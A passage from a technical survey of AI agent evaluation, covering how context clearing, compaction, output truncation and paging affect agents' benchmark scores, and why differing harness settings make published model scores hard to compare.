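Some of the gain comes from the agent doing more work, which an evaluator could also achieve by running it several times. Xia and colleagues compared removal with repeated ordinary runs at equal numbers of tool calls, taking a majority vote among the confident answers. The best removal method did better on BrowseComp and on BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed collection of documents. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often to begin with, repeated ordinary runs did as well or better.

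### Web-research scores with and without removal

Laboratories often use context management for their published search scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a BrowseComp score of 76.8 from a harness that performs full resets and also prompts the model to answer before its turns run out. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a reset at 95,000 tokens. A single score from such a setup doesn't show how much removing context contributed.

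Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K3 model scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with its full context window of about a million tokens and 91.2% with compaction at 300,000 tokens, according to IntuitionLabs' *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026). The 0.8-point difference is too small to mean much. If Moonshot used all 1,266 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Studies of smaller models have found much larger differences. *ClueFlow* (2026) reports that fully resetting the context at 64,000 tokens raised one trained search agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 28.6% to 41.8%. Zhang and colleagues tested clearing earlier tool outputs with many models, always keeping the outputs of the last five turns and allowing up to 500 turns. The agent could reopen any page it had seen.

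| Model | Test | Whole history | With removal | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | BrowseComp | 90.4% | 91.2% | Compaction |
| Qwen3-30B, trained for search | BrowseComp-Plus | 28.6% | 41.8% | Full reset |
| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | Clearing |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.5% | 84.3% | Clearing |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | Clearing |
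| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | Clearing |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the quality of the search engine and the skill of the model. With a weak, keyword-based engine, clearing earlier outputs added only 3 to 7 points, because the agent rarely found the right documents. The gain was largest when a model of middling ability used a good engine, because the model had the evidence in its context but couldn't pick it out. Models that already scored above about 70% gained little or nothing.

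The losses are less certain than the gains. The GAIA percentages imply a set of 103 questions, so GPT-OSS-120B lost only five of them, and it gained 8 points from clearing on xbench-DeepSearch. But a net change near zero can also include real gains and losses that cancel out. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same with and without clearing because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Qwen3.5-35B gained about three for each one it lost.

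With clearing, agents also made 20 to 92 more tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus, depending on the model and the search engine. A tight turn cap would therefore have hurt agents with clearing more than those without it. Clearing reduced total token use on questions that agents answered correctly only with clearing, but greatly increased it on questions they answered correctly only without clearing, because they had to search for pages again and reopen them.

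What the summary includes can matter as much as the method. Anthropic's published BrowseComp setup compacts the context at 200,000 tokens and has a total budget of 3 million. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, explains that the setup also instructs the summarising model to repeat the original question word for word. Without that instruction, the summary may include the agent's findings but omit the question. On long questions, the agent then frequently asks the user to restate the question and scores zero. An outside evaluator using the default summary could easily mistake this for a weakness of the model.

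### Sixty-five policies on coding tasks

Early evidence on coding agents favoured the simplest approach, clearing earlier tool outputs. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer and colleagues, 2025) compared clearing with model-written summaries on SWE-bench. Clearing solved as many problems at half the cost, according to *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026).

Satish and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin have since made a much broader comparison, testing 65 policies on three openly available models. They ran each combination of policy, model and task three times, for nearly 35,000 runs. The tasks were 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 40 from Terminal-Bench 1.0. The harness had no context management of its own, so the team could change method, trigger and depth separately.

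The team set very low thresholds for removing history. They first ran each model with its whole history and recorded the largest context in each run. The main threshold was a context size that about 85% of these runs had exceeded, between 13,000 and 21,000 tokens on SWE-bench and only 3,000 or 4,000 on Terminal-Bench. The models could handle at least 65,000 tokens. The study therefore tests a harness that removes history early and often, while most products wait much longer.

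These are the shares of SWE-bench problems solved, with a depth of 0.5 where the method has an adjustable depth:

| Policy | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 53.0% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Truncation | 44.3% | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Clearing at the trigger | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.7% |
| Clearing after every step | 51.3% | 38.7% | 41.3% |
| Compaction of the whole history | 42.0% | 52.7% | 28.3% |
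| Clearing, then compaction | 52.0% | 54.3% | 36.3% |

Qwen and GLM scored about the same with earlier tool outputs cleared after every step as with the whole history, but Devstral scored 17 points lower. Truncation lowered Qwen's score by 9 points and left Devstral's unchanged. Devstral leads Qwen by 3 points when nothing is removed, but an evaluator who applied per-step clearing to both models for fairness would find Qwen 13 points ahead.

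Step and time limits contributed to some of these losses. With per-step clearing, Devstral's runs took 42% longer and often ended at the harness's step limit. GLM's runs with compaction often hit the 25-minute time limit. Both drops might have been smaller with looser limits, so these scores don't cleanly measure how much missing information lowers each model's performance.

An agent can also solve different tasks under two policies even when the totals are similar. Satish and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. By this count, Qwen solved 53 tasks with its whole history and 52 with clearing followed by compaction, but the 52 included 7 tasks it hadn't solved with its whole history and left out 8 that it had. Across all the policies, it gained 2 to 7 tasks and lost 6 to 14. Some of these changes must be due to chance.

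Using fewer tokens didn't always make runs faster. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen often took 20 to 80% longer under policies that cut token use to about a third, because it made more calls to replace the removed information and the summaries took time to write. A task that normally takes 10 minutes would then take 12 to 18, so a run that would have succeeded could time out under a 15-minute limit. The real slowdown may be larger, because the comparison leaves out runs that hit the time limit. Of the 12 policies in the main comparison, 11 lowered Qwen's success rate on Terminal-Bench, by 5 to 13 percentage points.

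Saving tokens doesn't save a proportional amount of money, because everything after an edit loses the cache discount. Qwen used a similar number of tokens with both versions of clearing, but the team estimated that clearing at the trigger cut input costs by 29%, while clearing after every step cut them by only 5%.

The team varied the trigger and depth on a smaller set of 25 SWE-bench tasks. For Qwen, raising the trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens reduced removals from 4.9 to 1.2 per attempt, and the score with compaction rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. Increasing the depth from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the score with truncation from 61.3% to 50.7%, but seemed to help compaction, whose score rose from 50.7% to 60.0%, possibly because a deeper summary leaves more room before the next one. Each figure comes from only 75 attempts.

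Two choices raised all three models' scores on SWE-bench. Keeping recent turns verbatim, instead of summarising everything, added 7 to 9 points, and clearing old tool outputs before writing the summary added 8 to 10 points. A good summariser also matters. With plain compaction, the score of Qwen's agent fell from 53.3% to 37.3% and 28.0% when two smaller models wrote the summaries.

### Letting the agent decide

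A fixed trigger can fire in the middle of a piece of reasoning, whereas the agent can wait until it has finished with a file, so several groups have let the agent decide when to shorten its context. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, using NOOA, a harness developed by their employer, NVIDIA. They limited the context to sizes from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and compared two arrangements. In one, the harness summarised the history at 80% of the limit and kept the ten latest events. In the other, the agent could replace any stretch of its history with a summary and retrieve the originals from an archive. It could see how full its context was and was told to consider compacting only once it reached 85%.

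Letting the agent decide what to remove from its context helped most on 90 questions about US government finances, which require the agent to read long documents. With context limited to 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness decided what to remove and 56% when the model did. Kimi K3 scored 41% and 43%, but processed 41% fewer tokens when it made the decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower when it made the decisions, except when the context limit was large. The differences shrank as the limit rose. On 22 machine-learning competitions, which need much less context, the differences were small and appeared only at the lowest limits.

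These results can't show how much of GPT's gain comes from better timing, because the self-managing agent also had the archive, and GPT went back to archived material after about 19% of its compactions. Testing automatic compaction with an archive would be useful.

Busch and colleagues tested seven models in long sessions that resemble a user working through many tasks in one chat. Each model had a million-token context window, so it never had to remove anything. In one condition, the models had tools for compacting their history and replacing individual outputs with notes, along with a paragraph of advice. In the other, they had no such tools or advice, and their context kept growing. The "mixed" sessions contained short programming exercises and multi-step scientific problems. The "hard" sessions also included tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The table shows results without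 the tools first, then with them, over three sessions of each kind.

| Model | Scientific steps solved in mixed sessions (of 80) | Cost per mixed session | Steps and tasks solved in hard sessions (of 51) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 → 77 | \$8.37 → \$4.80 | 35 → 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72 → 71 | \$7.30 → \$5.03 | 34 → 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 → 71 | \$60.39 → \$31.61 | not tested |
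| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 → 70 | \$19.14 → \$19.46 | 35 → 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73 → 65 | \$5.37 → \$4.50 | 32 → 32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 → 50 | \$2.72 → \$2.71 | 31 → 29 |
| Muse Wonder | 56 → 53 | \$14.35 → \$17.16 | not tested |

The cost savings for Opus, Sol and Astra are clear, but most changes in score are too small to interpret. For example, Sonnet lost 8 steps in the mixed sessions although it compacted in only one of the three, so either that session went very badly or much of the loss is chance. Fable saved no money in the mixed sessions because Anthropic charges only a fortieth of the normal input price for text that Fable reads from the cache, so keeping a long unchanged history is cheap.

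Opus managed its context well in this study, but in NVIDIA's it edited its history in only 4% of tasks. Different instructions probably explain much of this gap. Busch and colleagues advised models to compact whenever they finished a substantial piece of work, and their sessions contained dozens of separate tasks. Devoto and colleagues told models to wait until the context was 85% full. When they dropped that instruction, Opus compacted regularly, with the context at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit.

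Compacting early can lower scores. Without the instruction to wait, Kimi and DeepSeek also compacted much sooner, and at limits of 128,000 tokens and above they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. A harness that offers context tools therefore also measures how well a model manages its context, and a single sentence in the prompt can change how the model uses those tools.

### When removal frees attention and when it destroys evidence

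Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context, support removing old tool outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured attention in three models at the start of each reasoning step. The models' own earlier reasoning received 54% of the attention and tool outputs received 26%, although the outputs were far longer. Most of the attention to outputs went to the latest ones. Agents also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a run. However, these results are averages, and they can hide an old output that becomes important later, such as the newspaper page in the burial example, which would look unused until turn 60.

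Recent coding results also suggest that agents can do without much of their history. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of SWE-bench Verified with its full context, 73.3% with compaction at 32,000 tokens and 71.9% at 16,000. The score fell noticeably only at 8,000 tokens, to 67.6%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that accuracy changed little for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token context windows, when compaction began at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse with earlier compaction on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers.

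The benchmarks may be part of the reason. Removing earlier tool outputs hurt Qwen less on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. Satish and colleagues suspect this is because a coding agent can reopen a file that is no longer in its context, and its own edits record much of what it has done. On Terminal-Bench, the agent may need the output of a command it ran long ago, and rerunning that command may take an hour or give a different result because the system has changed.

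Compaction can also drop instructions that were mentioned only once. According to Busch and colleagues, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that side constraints, such as a rule about what the agent may not do, survive compaction only about 17% of the time. In Busch and colleagues' own sessions, models that managed their own context recalled every planted fact, even across compactions, but the researchers had told them that facts and standing instructions must survive, and asked about them directly. If an agent's summary omits a rule, the agent can't know that the rule existed, and a benchmark that checks only the finished work may not reveal the omission.

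Removing earlier outputs therefore suits long searches through mostly irrelevant pages that the agent can reopen, and sessions made up of separate tasks. Keeping the full history is safer when later steps depend on exact early results, when those results are hard or impossible to obtain again, or when the whole run fits comfortably in the context window. Many real tasks have features of both groups. For example, an agent investigating a server failure may read thousands of irrelevant log lines and one important one, and the server may delete its logs before the agent recognises which line matters.

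## Data that reaches the agent in pages or cut to length

Some data never reaches the agent at all, because a tool finds more than it returns, like the search in the login example. What happens to the rest depends on how the tool delivers its data:

- **Truncation** cuts the output at a fixed length. The rest is lost unless the agent runs another command that happens to return it.
- **Paging** returns the data one part at a time, and the agent can ask for the next part.
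- **A direct query** runs a search, a filter or the agent's own code over all the data and returns only the result.

Harnesses often combine paging and truncation. Pydantic, which makes a Python framework for agents, documents an option called spilling, in which the harness stores the full output and the agent reads slices of it or searches it. With plain truncation, the harness keeps no copy, so it adds a notice telling the model to run the tool again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a design rule that every result has a maximum size and the full output stays retrievable.

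### How much one call returns

*SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early coding agent with a file viewer that showed a fixed number of lines at a time and let the agent jump to other parts of the file. The system also capped the length of all tool outputs, at a default of 100,000 characters (roughly 25,000 tokens) according to Kumar. Most outputs were far shorter because the tools were designed to return only a few hundred tokens.

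Many other caps are much tighter. The table covers the coding harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the grading agent from Sanayei and colleagues, and a test in which agents check physics simulations, from *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows are agent frameworks that Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined for *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*. (This is a different Sehgal from the one behind the negotiation experiments.)

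| Harness | Cap on one tool result | What happens to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | Cut, with a notice |
| Fan and colleagues | 24,000 characters; 100 search hits by default | Cut; the agent can narrow its search |
| Sanayei and colleagues | 24,000 characters; 20 search hits by default | The agent sees the start and end, and can read long events from any position |
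| Berman and colleagues | 4,000 characters | Cut; the agent can analyse saved data with code |
| smolagents | 20,000 characters | The framework deletes the middle |
| langchain-core | 500 characters | The framework keeps only the start |

Some truncation rules give the agent far less data when a result is only slightly larger. A change proposed at the software company GitLab would shorten any output above 100 KiB to 5 KiB and add a notice, so a 101 KiB file would lose 95% of its text while a 99 KiB file would arrive whole.

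An output cap that rarely applies can still affect most runs. In the coding runs that Kumar analysed, the harness truncated only 518 of 56,164 outputs, but these occurred in 367 of the 600 runs. The true share may be higher, because the data exclude agents that reached their turn limit, and an agent that keeps rereading a huge log is likely to reach it.

When a notice tells agents that output was cut, they often run a narrower command next. They did so 76.9% of the time when the notice also suggested how to narrow the command, and 44.0% of the time when it didn't, though the second figure comes from only 50 cases. The two kinds of notice were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the situations in which they appeared. The records also don't show whether the agent recovered the missing text.

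### Reading 12,000 records in 60 turns

Suppose an agent has to find one fraudulent payment among 12,000 records. The tool returns pages of 100, and the agent has 60 turns for reading, at one page per turn. The share of the data it sees, its coverage, is

$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{T k s}{N}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, $k$ the number of pages per turn, $s$ the number of records per page and $N$ the total number of records. Here that is 60 × 1 × 100 / 12,000, or one half.

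If the payment is at a random position, the agent has a 50% chance of seeing it. If the tool sorts by date, oldest first, and the payment is among the latest, the chance is zero. Running the test ten times wouldn't help, because the agent would read the same first 60 pages each time. The agent could start from the last page or pick pages at random, but only if the tool accepts page numbers. Many tools instead return a cursor, a code that leads only to the next page.

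The odds are different with several relevant records. If three fraudulent payments are placed independently, the agent has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one and a 12.5% chance of seeing all three. Partial coverage is therefore much less of a problem when a question needs only one piece of evidence than when it needs a complete list.

Coverage also depends on how many pages the agent requests per turn. An agent that requests two can request all 12,000 records under the same turn cap, but it may not receive them all. If each record takes 300 characters, a page takes 30,000, and a harness with a cap of 24,000 delivers only the first 80 records of each page. After all 120 pages, the agent would still have missed 2,400 records, and without a notice it would have no sign that any were missing.

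A filter avoids these problems. If the agent asks for payments above a certain amount to accounts opened that week, the database checks every record and may return the right one in a single turn. But the agent has to know what to ask for. A filter for "refund" misses a payment labelled "reversal", which an agent reading page by page might notice.

### Records that the agent must compare

Some questions can be answered only by comparing two records. For example, two suppliers with different names may share a bank account, and neither record looks suspicious alone. Suppose the agent now has enough turns to read all 120 pages in order, but its harness clears old outputs and keeps only the latest 10 pages in context. The agent can see both records at once only if they are at most nine pages apart.

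With $n$ pages, of which the latest $w$ stay in context, the chance that $m$ randomly placed records are ever visible together is approximately

$$P = \frac{(n-w+1)\,w^m - (n-w)\,(w-1)^m}{n^m}$$

The first term counts the placements that fit into each window of $w$ consecutive pages. The second subtracts placements counted more than once because neighbouring windows overlap. For two records, this gives (111 × 100 − 110 × 81) / 14,400 = 2,190 / 14,400, or about 15%. For three records, the result is 1.8%. The agent has displayed every record, but about 85% of pairs never appeared in the same window.

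If the agent also has only 60 turns, it sees both records in about 25% of cases and sees them together in about 7%.

Notes can help, since they stay in context after the harness clears the page. An agent that writes down each supplier's account number can spot the match 80 pages later, but it has to know that account numbers matter before it reaches the second record. Writing a note on every record would use a lot of context. At 10 tokens each, notes on all 12,000 would take 120,000 tokens.

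Processing the data with code solves the problem more thoroughly. If the agent's scripts can access the data, one script can fetch all 120 pages, compare the account numbers of all 72 million pairs and print only the matches. The rest of the data never has to enter the context, so page size and context clearing matter little.

The agents in Berman and colleagues' test had at most six actions for investigating a simulation, and each tool result held at most 4,000 characters, so they could read no more than 24,000 characters of results. But a script could save the numbers from a simulation to a file, and a second script could analyse the whole file and print a short finding. The best agent used only 2.4 actions on average. It judged about 95% of the simulations correctly, but it had judged 93% correctly from reading the code alone.

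### The same network through pages and through queries

Martins, Kumar and colleagues at Ericsson (2026) compared the two kinds of access in *Semantic Network Management*. They generated data for an artificial 5G network and asked two versions of an agent 72 questions, such as which customers a group of alarms affected. One version used standard industry interfaces, which return filtered lists in pages. The other wrote queries in SPARQL, a language for searching linked data. Both had up to 25 turns per question and attempted each question twice.

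On a small network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86% of the tasks with the standard interfaces and 88% with queries. On a network with 28 times as many radio cells, it solved 78% with the standard interfaces and 100% with queries. Queries also reduced data calls on the larger network from 17.6 to 9.7 per task.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of querying instead of paging, because the searchable version also identified which records in different systems described the same piece of equipment. The other agent had to work that out itself. Martins and colleagues do not determine how much of the gain came from the query language alone.

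Even with the standard interfaces, GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved the necessary evidence in 99% of the tasks on the larger network, so coverage wasn't its main problem. But the evidence often arrived inside long lists, with nothing to connect it to the question, and the agent still got about a fifth of the tasks wrong. In a typical error, two nationwide services depended on a faulty cell, and the agent found one but overlooked the other, along with a customer who used only the second. Queries helped by returning related records together.

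### What a cut deletes

The most detailed measurements of lost tool output come from Sehgal and colleagues, whose agent diagnoses computer faults from recordings of Linux operating system activity. In 720 runs, the harness cut short 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. The model's context window had plenty of room for the full results, since the largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75% of it.

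Almost all of the lost data was of certain kinds. The tools returned JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and always listed the fields in the same order. The harness cut this text at a fixed length, which kept the first fields, removed the last ones and left invalid JSON. When one tool's results were cut, the model received one field in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

The first field listed processes that started during the recording, and the second listed containers that were already running. When the fault started a new process, the agent found the culprit in 40 to 55 of 60 runs, depending on the setup, compared with 0 to 24 of 60 when the culprit was already running.

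The second kind of fault may be harder to diagnose, so this match doesn't prove that the cut caused the errors. The team had also added two analysis tools when it repaired the cut, so a later improvement could have come from those. It therefore ran a controlled experiment that kept the agent, model, tools and task the same, and wrote down its predictions beforehand. The repaired harness shortened long results by removing whole rows, which left every field present. The table shows results for faults that started a new process, with medians for the work done per run.

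| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Computations | Findings per computation | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 | +5% |
| With the cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 | +14% |
| Fields in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 | −12% |

The cut made the agent do more work but didn't make it less accurate. Tool calls rose by 28%, or by 43% when the fields were also reversed, and the number of computations nearly doubled, while the agent recorded the same number of findings. Reversing the fields without cutting anything didn't increase the work, so the order alone can't explain the rise.

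Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the cut would now delete the list that contained the culprit. The cut did remove the culprit from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. The culprit was the busiest process in the recording, with 14% of all activity, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent computed. The team concluded that a cut lowers accuracy only when the agent has no other way to find the answer.

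Under tight limits, the extra work could also lead to wrong answers. With a cap of 60 tool calls, the median repaired run would have finished, but the median run with truncated data would not have. An evaluator who tests a truncation rule under loose limits may therefore find it harmless, then see scores fall after adding a stricter turn cap.

A smaller test used a recording from a real deployment with 21 containers. The culprit was one of five similar Java containers, each responsible for about 1.4% of the activity, so it did not stand out. The listing was 33,370 characters long, but the harness capped it at 6,000, which left 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. The agent named the culprit in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 runs with the cut.

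These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the cut had no effect on accuracy, all three successes would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues say the causal question remains open, and they plan an experiment in which the culprit is visible only in the deleted data. Their evidence so far comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task.

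The overall share of cut results can understate the risk for particular kinds of output. In a replay of 864 recorded results from 31 runs, only 2.5% were too long for the cap, but these included half of the process listings and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analysis code. Having the agent search the data with code may therefore not prevent cuts, because a script that searches all the data can still print more than the harness will deliver.

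### When the agent finds nothing

If an agent reports that it found no fraudulent payment, the data may contain none, the agent may have overlooked one, or there may be one in the part of the data it never received. The report usually reads the same in all three cases.

How much the report should reassure anyone depends on coverage. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the data contain a fraudulent payment. Let $c$ be the coverage, and $d$ the chance that the agent notices the payment if it sees it. If the payment's position is random and the agent raises no false alarms, the probability that one exists after the agent has found nothing is

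$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-cd)}{1-pcd}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$, reading all the data lowers the probability from 50% to 9%, while reading half lowers it only to 35%. If the tool sorts such payments to the end and the agent never reads that far, the probability stays at 50%.

Agents can easily take an empty search result to mean that the data doesn't exist. In the Ericsson study, the weaker GPT-4.1 filtered lists by identifiers that those lists didn't contain, got empty results and concluded on most of the relevant tasks that no customer was affected. Martins and colleagues also tested the standard interfaces without an agent, by looking up 20 known records of each of five types. They found all 100 records when they entered the identifier in the identifier field, but none when they entered it in the name field.

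Some tools make it hard for an agent to tell an incomplete search from one that found nothing. The text search in Fan and colleagues' harness silently skips files larger than 10 MB, so an agent that searches a 12 MB log for an error message gets an empty result whether or not the message is there. The same problem arises between agents. In a separate set of tests by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 subagents passed nothing on to the agent that wrote the verdict. About half of the 554 had stopped exactly at their step limit, so a subagent that passed nothing on may not have finished its search.

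Better tool messages would remove some of the ambiguity. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* replaces empty output with a sentence saying that the command finished without output. That distinguishes an empty result from a crash, but the agent also needs to know how much the tool searched. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, recommends that tools indicate when there are no more results. An invalid page cursor should produce an error, because a tool that quietly returns the first page again could make an incomplete listing look complete.

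Sanayei and colleagues limit each claim that something is absent to the data their grading agent has checked. To establish that another agent never called a certain tool, the harness checks every recorded tool call and returns a short answer. An exploratory search without matches, or a shortened view of a file, doesn't count as evidence about data the grading agent hasn't examined.

Evaluators can measure coverage and attention separately by planting test records at known positions. In the example with 12,000 records, they could plant one fraudulent payment in every block of 500, 24 in total, and ask the agent to list all it finds. The first 60 pages would contain 12 of them. If the agent reports 11 of those 12 and none from later pages, it is finding nearly all the planted payments in the pages it reads, and the problem is coverage. If it reads all 120 pages and reports only 12, scattered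 across the data, it is overlooking records it received.

The planted records have to resemble real ones. If they all contain an unusual word, the agent can find them with one search that would miss a real one. If the task is to find a single payment, the evaluator should plant only one per run and vary its position from run to run, since the agent will probably stop once it finds one.

The test also needs clean copies with nothing planted. Martins and colleagues included one question about alarms that had no cause in the data, and in all eight attempts the agent blamed a piece of equipment anyway. Sanayei and colleagues used 637 pairs of recordings, each pair having one recording with a planted fault and one without. Their grading agent caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies. Its task was easier than an open-ended search because each test asked about the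 specific behaviour the researchers had altered.

Evaluators can judge the effect of paging or truncation only if they record what the model actually received. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares two caps on tool output, 100,000 and 30,000 bytes, on 12 coding tasks. Cost and token use barely changed, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence that truncation did not explain the harness's costs. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so no one can tell whether any output was long enough to reach either cap.

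## When different settings make two models' scores incomparable

Suppose one company reports that its model solved 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and another company reports 50% for its own. A simple argument says that this gap of 20 points need not be a gap between the models:

- Settings change scores.
- Published scores often come from different settings.
- Models respond differently to the same setting.

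Part of the 20 points may therefore come from the settings. Even when evaluators test both models with the same settings, the gap depends on which settings they choose, unless changing the settings shifts every model's score by the same amount.

### What would defeat each premise

A setting affects scores only if changing it moves them more than a rerun would. Experiments that changed only one or two settings have found clear effects. Anthropic's hardware experiment moved a score by 6 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed but changed how the harness shortened old tool outputs and how it reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt, the agent solved 72 of 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 43. The same changes also helped three other models. Some swaps of whole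 harnesses, however, moved scores little more than a rerun would, as later examples show.

Evaluators mostly haven't settled on common settings, which makes their published scores hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) looked at earlier tests of the models on its list and found that four or more of them had been tested in the same harness on only 2 of its 9 benchmarks. Companies' own harnesses also differ in their limits. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a context window of 272,000 tokens for OpenAI's Codex and 1 million for Anthropic's Claude Code, so a test of GPT in Codex against Claude in Claude Code also compares two window sizes.

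These differences can easily exceed the gaps between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code. If the lowest of the six gained as much from a better harness, it would overtake the other five. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested clearing in search agents.)

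If harnesses affected all models equally, the gaps between models' scores would stay the same, within chance, in every harness. The earlier results on clearing count against this, since clearing after every step lowered one coding model's score by 17 points and barely affected two others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the hypothesis directly in a preregistered study, running five models in three harness designs on questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The results rejected the hypothesis that the designs affected all models equally (p < 0.0001).

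Starace had also predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. But on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model in the study, Opus 4.7, had the largest range, with 28 points between its best and worst designs. That range excludes runs that broke because of a faulty connection to Anthropic, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. One of the three designs also had different tools from the other two, so the study doesn't show how much of the range comes from the harness's structure.

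### Equal shifts, changed gaps and reversals

Different settings can distort a comparison in three ways. In each table below, two models take the same test under tight limits and again under loose ones. In the mildest case, the limits shift both scores equally:

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 |
| A's lead | 10 | 10 |

Suppose model A's developer tests it with loose limits, model B's developer tests it with tight ones, and A scores 20 points higher. If both models were tested with the same limits, A would lead by 10 points, whether those limits were loose or tight. Evaluators who knew from other models that loose limits add 10 points could add 10 to B's score instead of rerunning it.

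Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in which changing the harness lowered two models' scores by the same amount. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when it ran in a general-purpose harness instead of one built for coding, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, so Claude led by 22 points in both harnesses. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so adding 34 points would not have corrected every model's score. Equal drops also can't continue indefinitely, because a model at 12% can't lose another 34 points.

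In the next case, the limits change the size of the gap:

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 68 |
| A's lead | 10 | 2 |

Matching the limits still removes the false lead of 20 points, but the result now depends on which limits both models get. A leads by 10 points under tight limits and by 2 under loose ones, and neither lead can be predicted from the other.

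The best-measured example comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran two openly available coding models ten times each on all of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses:

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral's lead | 32.1 | 0.5 |

With ten runs per cell, chance can't explain a change of that size. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would call the models equal, but an evaluator who used only nano-agent would call one model twice as good as the other.

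Finally, the limits can reverse the order:

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 66 |
| Model B | 50 | 72 |
| A's lead | 10 | −6 |

If A's developer again uses loose limits and B's uses tight ones, A appears to lead by 16 points, even though B is better under loose limits. In a real case of this kind, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench when time was short but trailed it at the full limit.

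Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be A's lead under the first and second settings. The difference $d_1 - d_2$ is 0 in the table with equal shifts, 8 in the one where the gap changes, and 16 in the one where the order reverses. If A leads under the first setting, the order reverses when $d_1 - d_2$ is larger than $d_1$, which makes $d_2$ negative. The change in setting therefore has to favor the other model by more than 2 points to reverse a 2-point lead, and by more than 30 to reverse a 30-point lead.

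Some studies find that rankings barely change when the harness does. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 kept the same order in three harness setups. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to predict results across eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Changing the harness made the predicted scores less accurate, but the predicted order remained accurate. It helps explain these findings that a list running from weak models to strong ones contains many large gaps, which changing the harness rarely reverses. But buyers and journalists mostly care about the top few entries, which tend to have similar scores.

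### Claude and GPT in four harnesses

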